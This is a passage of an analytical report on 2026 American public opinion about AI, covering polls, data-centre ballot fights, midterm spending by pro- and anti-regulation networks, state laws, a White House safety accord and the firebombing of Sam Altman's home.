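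The Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC results are compatible, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that slowing it down would be wise. A slowdown also has drawbacks that neither question mentioned. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But few people would pick the less responsible option when the question is worded that way. AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

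By November the mood looked darker still. In an NBC exit poll of people who voted in that month's midterm elections, two thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The three polls that asked about harm cannot be lined up as a trend, however:

| Date in 2026 | Who answered | What they judged | Harmful | Helpful |
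|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Quinnipiac: adults, by telephone | AI's effect on their daily lives | 55% | 34% |
| September | Reuters/Ipsos: adults, online | AI's effect on society | 39% | 11% |
| November | NBC exit poll: voters | AI's effect on society | About 67% | At most a third |

The fall in the "harmful" column over the summer and its rise in the autumn probably reflect differences between the polls rather than changes in opinion. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample gave no opinion, while nearly everyone in the other two polls seems to have chosen a side. Voters also differ from adults in general. Only Reuters/Ipsos repeated its question during the most eventful months, and it found a rise of 3 points.

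### What alarm can take credit for

The rise from 36% to 39% could be due to chance. If Reuters/Ipsos polled about as many people in August as it had earlier, the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −1 to +7 points. If the rise was real and came entirely from the 69% who had followed the calls for a slowdown, the average effect on them would be about 4 points (3 ÷ 0.69). That would be a modest result for a month in which an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and the company's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. Still, 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, and a slow climb over several months could add up to a larger change.

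People had other reasons to worry during the same months. Employers had blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts by the end of October, about one in five of those they had announced that year, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*. Residents across the country were fighting data centres, and executives were warning about unemployment and catastrophe, often in the same interview.

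The 31% who had not followed the calls are probably not a good control group, because people who ignore such news probably differ in other ways from those who read it. They may care less about politics or have less time. Even without following the calls, they could have lost a job or received a higher electricity bill.

Data centres allow a rough check, because pollsters asked people why they objected to them. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building one in their community. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* explains that respondents gave reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), broad distrust of AI and its makers (13%) and utility costs (10%). Quinnipiac instead offered opponents a list of three reasons, and 72% of them agreed that electricity costs were one. The list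 did not include distrust of AI, so Quinnipiac's results make the opposition look more like an ordinary planning dispute than it may be.

Opposition to a local data centre was also 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll. The two polls used different methods, so the match could be partly a coincidence. But if the Hugging Face break-in had turned many people against everything connected with AI, the August figure should have been higher.

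Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, as saying that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing". He said they felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control. At the same event, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that the executives' public warnings had reinforced existing anxieties about technology companies. His view resembles Gavin Baker's complaint to Amodei in August, but he gives the warnings a smaller role.

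If alarm changed any belief, it was probably the narrower one that AI systems may slip out of human control. In Anthropic's survey of late 2025, fewer people worried about AI going rogue than about crime or terrorism. By September 2026, most Americans told CBS that they worried about models acting on their own to harm people. The questions differed, so the change may be smaller than it looks. A shift in this one belief would still fit the experiments, in which people mostly changed their minds about the subject they had just read about.

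A large survey could estimate how much of the worry came from local projects by comparing residents of otherwise similar counties with and without a proposed data centre in 2026. A survey that interviewed a few hundred people every day could show whether opinion jumped in the days after a disclosure. Neither would separate the effect of Amodei's essay from that of Coxon's resignation a few days earlier, because each reached the whole country at once. That would take an experiment that showed the essay to some of the people who had missed it.

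People can worry about AI without knowing what to do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on his motorway, and brought up the film *Terminator*. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that someone who sees a large threat and no remedy will not act, though Theusch might still have voted.

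### What voters did in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Several reports gave some of the credit to hostility towards the AI industry, among them Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. How far AI affected people's votes depends on which poll one believes:

- **One cause.** Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1%, its founder Brent Buchanan told the audience of a *Newsweek* webinar.
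- **One of many causes.** NBC's exit poll asked how much data centres had mattered to people's votes for Congress. Another 33% called them a "major" factor on top of the 23% who called them "crucial", according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

The gap between 1% and 56% comes mostly from the question format. A voter who cares most about prices will name prices when allowed only one answer, but may still call data centres a major factor when asked about them separately. Data centres also affect electricity bills, so some people who called them crucial may have been thinking of the cost of living. The 1% is the better measure of salience, and it suggests that the events of 2026 had not made AI a leading issue. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as the main concerns.

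People cared about AI even though it was not a top issue for them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters may welcome AI regulation even if the issue never decides their vote.

The results in individual races are hard to interpret. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even when party, ideology and demographics were taken into account. But Democrats had campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the view because their party held it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but still mostly voted Republican. Two governors grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Greg Abbott, the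 Republican governor of Texas, lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, won. Because the year was so good for Democrats, the governors' party probably explains these results better than their change of mind.

Local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on the subject itself. Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The side's one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement. Most places that held these votes already had an organised opposition, so the results don't show how the whole country would vote. Still, people turned out and made a binding or public choice, which goes well beyond telling a pollster they were worried.

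They did so over a building. Nobody voted in November on whether to slow down the training of AI models, and a town couldn't have enforced a slowdown.

### Money on both sides

Two political networks spent heavily to influence how strictly AI is regulated. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, spent at least $54 million.

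| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional candidates it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Share elected | 59% | 85% |

Leading the Future's higher share is misleading because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and combined cryptocurrency and AI money. The industries' side had lost nine of the 12 such races called by the morning after the election.

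Neither count measures what the spending achieved. The clearest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost the primary. According to NDTV Profit, the victory cost Leading the Future a further $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

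Critics who suspected Anthropic of regulatory capture can also cite its funding of Public First as proof, since the company says its industry needs rules and paid to elect people who would write them. Its supporters can answer that a company serious about regulation would have to do something like this, because its opponents were already spending.

Some candidates used the companies' warnings against them. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won easily in Georgia, said in his victory speech, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He repeated the warning, as some executives may have hoped politicians would, but his point was that the executives couldn't be trusted with the danger.

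### State laws, a voluntary accord and Congress

The main state laws were passed before the summer of 2026, so the break-ins can't have caused them. California passed its safety law in 2025, and New York finalised its own, the RAISE Act, by April 2026. The New York public broadcaster WXXI News reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Alarm may have helped in other ways. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's, both won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's support. In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds endorsed state rules after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

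The federal government responded with an accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. No law requires them to do so. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a week earlier, most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The accord left the companies to police themselves, which few of the people polled in 2026 trusted them to do.

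Congress did not pass an AI law in time to affect the November election. Trump favoured fast development, and the House, which Republicans then controlled, was in recess from September until after the election. Voters had little reason to expect more from the Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

Democrats promised to act once they took over. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey predicting a flood of subpoenas for technology executives. A subpoena needs only a committee majority, but a new law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out soon after the election. Delaying a bill is much easier than passing one, so a well-funded minority can resist public opinion for years.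 Voters who care about AI but don't base their vote on it put little pressure on the senators who would have to change their minds.

There is also no agreed remedy for job losses, which people fear most. Mamo said that Democrats did not yet have strong answers to workers' fears about their jobs. He suggested training and rules for layoffs caused by AI, but admitted that those layoffs would be hard to identify. Supporters of safety rules have more specific proposals, such as testing before release, mandatory incident reports and a dedicated federal agency. Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, wants Congress to adopt them together, because he thinks a gradual approach that begins with protecting children would be too slow.

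### Violence, and the argument over rhetoric

At about 3:40 a.m. on Friday 10 April, someone threw a bottle with a burning rag at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Security guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Thubron reports in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* that a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun at the house two days later. Police booked two people for negligent discharge of a weapon, a charge that does not suggest a planned attack. Nothing in the report connects them with views about AI.

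The Texan is charged with attempted murder and attempted arson and has pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. Details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

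Ellis and colleagues describe a wider rise in threats. Five days after the fire, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard he had come to warn someone that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened the children of its employees over something he claimed the company had stolen. His alleged motive was a personal grievance, not fear of AI.

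Altman blamed rhetoric, at least in part, for the attack on his home. In a blog post on the day of the fire, he mentioned an "incendiary article" about him from a few days earlier. Someone had told him the article would make things more dangerous, and NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Hints 'AI Anxiety' Behind Attack On His Home* reports that he had brushed the comment aside. He now thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

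Stop AI, a group that wants companies to stop developing the most advanced systems, condemned the attack. The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* quotes the group as saying that it does not condone "any violence whatsoever". In the same statement, it repeated its call for the industry to stop, for the sake of "the preservation of humanity".

Whether alarmist talk contributed depends partly on one man's reasons, which a court may examine. If he wrote the manifesto and meant it, hostility to AI companies shaped what he did, but that wouldn't show which words influenced him. He could have picked up the idea from a campaigner's warning about extinction, an article attacking Altman's character, news about lost jobs, an executive's forecasts, or Altman's own warnings over the years.

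A stronger charge is that believing a company is about to kill everyone leads to violence, because anyone who really believed it would feel entitled to stop the company by force. The most obvious reply is that attacking one executive would not stop the work. The company would replace him, its rivals would carry on, and the public would have a reason to see everyone who warned about AI as dangerous. So even someone who accepts the most frightening forecast has practical as well as moral reasons to reject violence. These reasons do not persuade everybody, and a person who is unwell may not consider them.

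Eight in ten Americans told Quinnipiac in March that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. That is roughly 200 million adults, and very few of them have threatened anyone, so concern about AI is useless for predicting violence. But if alarming messages made one person in 50 million dangerous, a campaign that reached the whole country would produce several attackers, and no survey could detect the effect. People who give warnings can't rule that out, but they can control whether they describe those they criticise as murderers or as mistaken and open to persuasion, and whether they tell their audience about something lawful to do.

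Threats may also change what the public hears. According to Ellis and colleagues, executives are reconsidering both their personal security and how they talk about their products. If they say less about the dangers, the public will lose warnings from the people who know the systems best, though many Americans already suspected those warnings were marketing.
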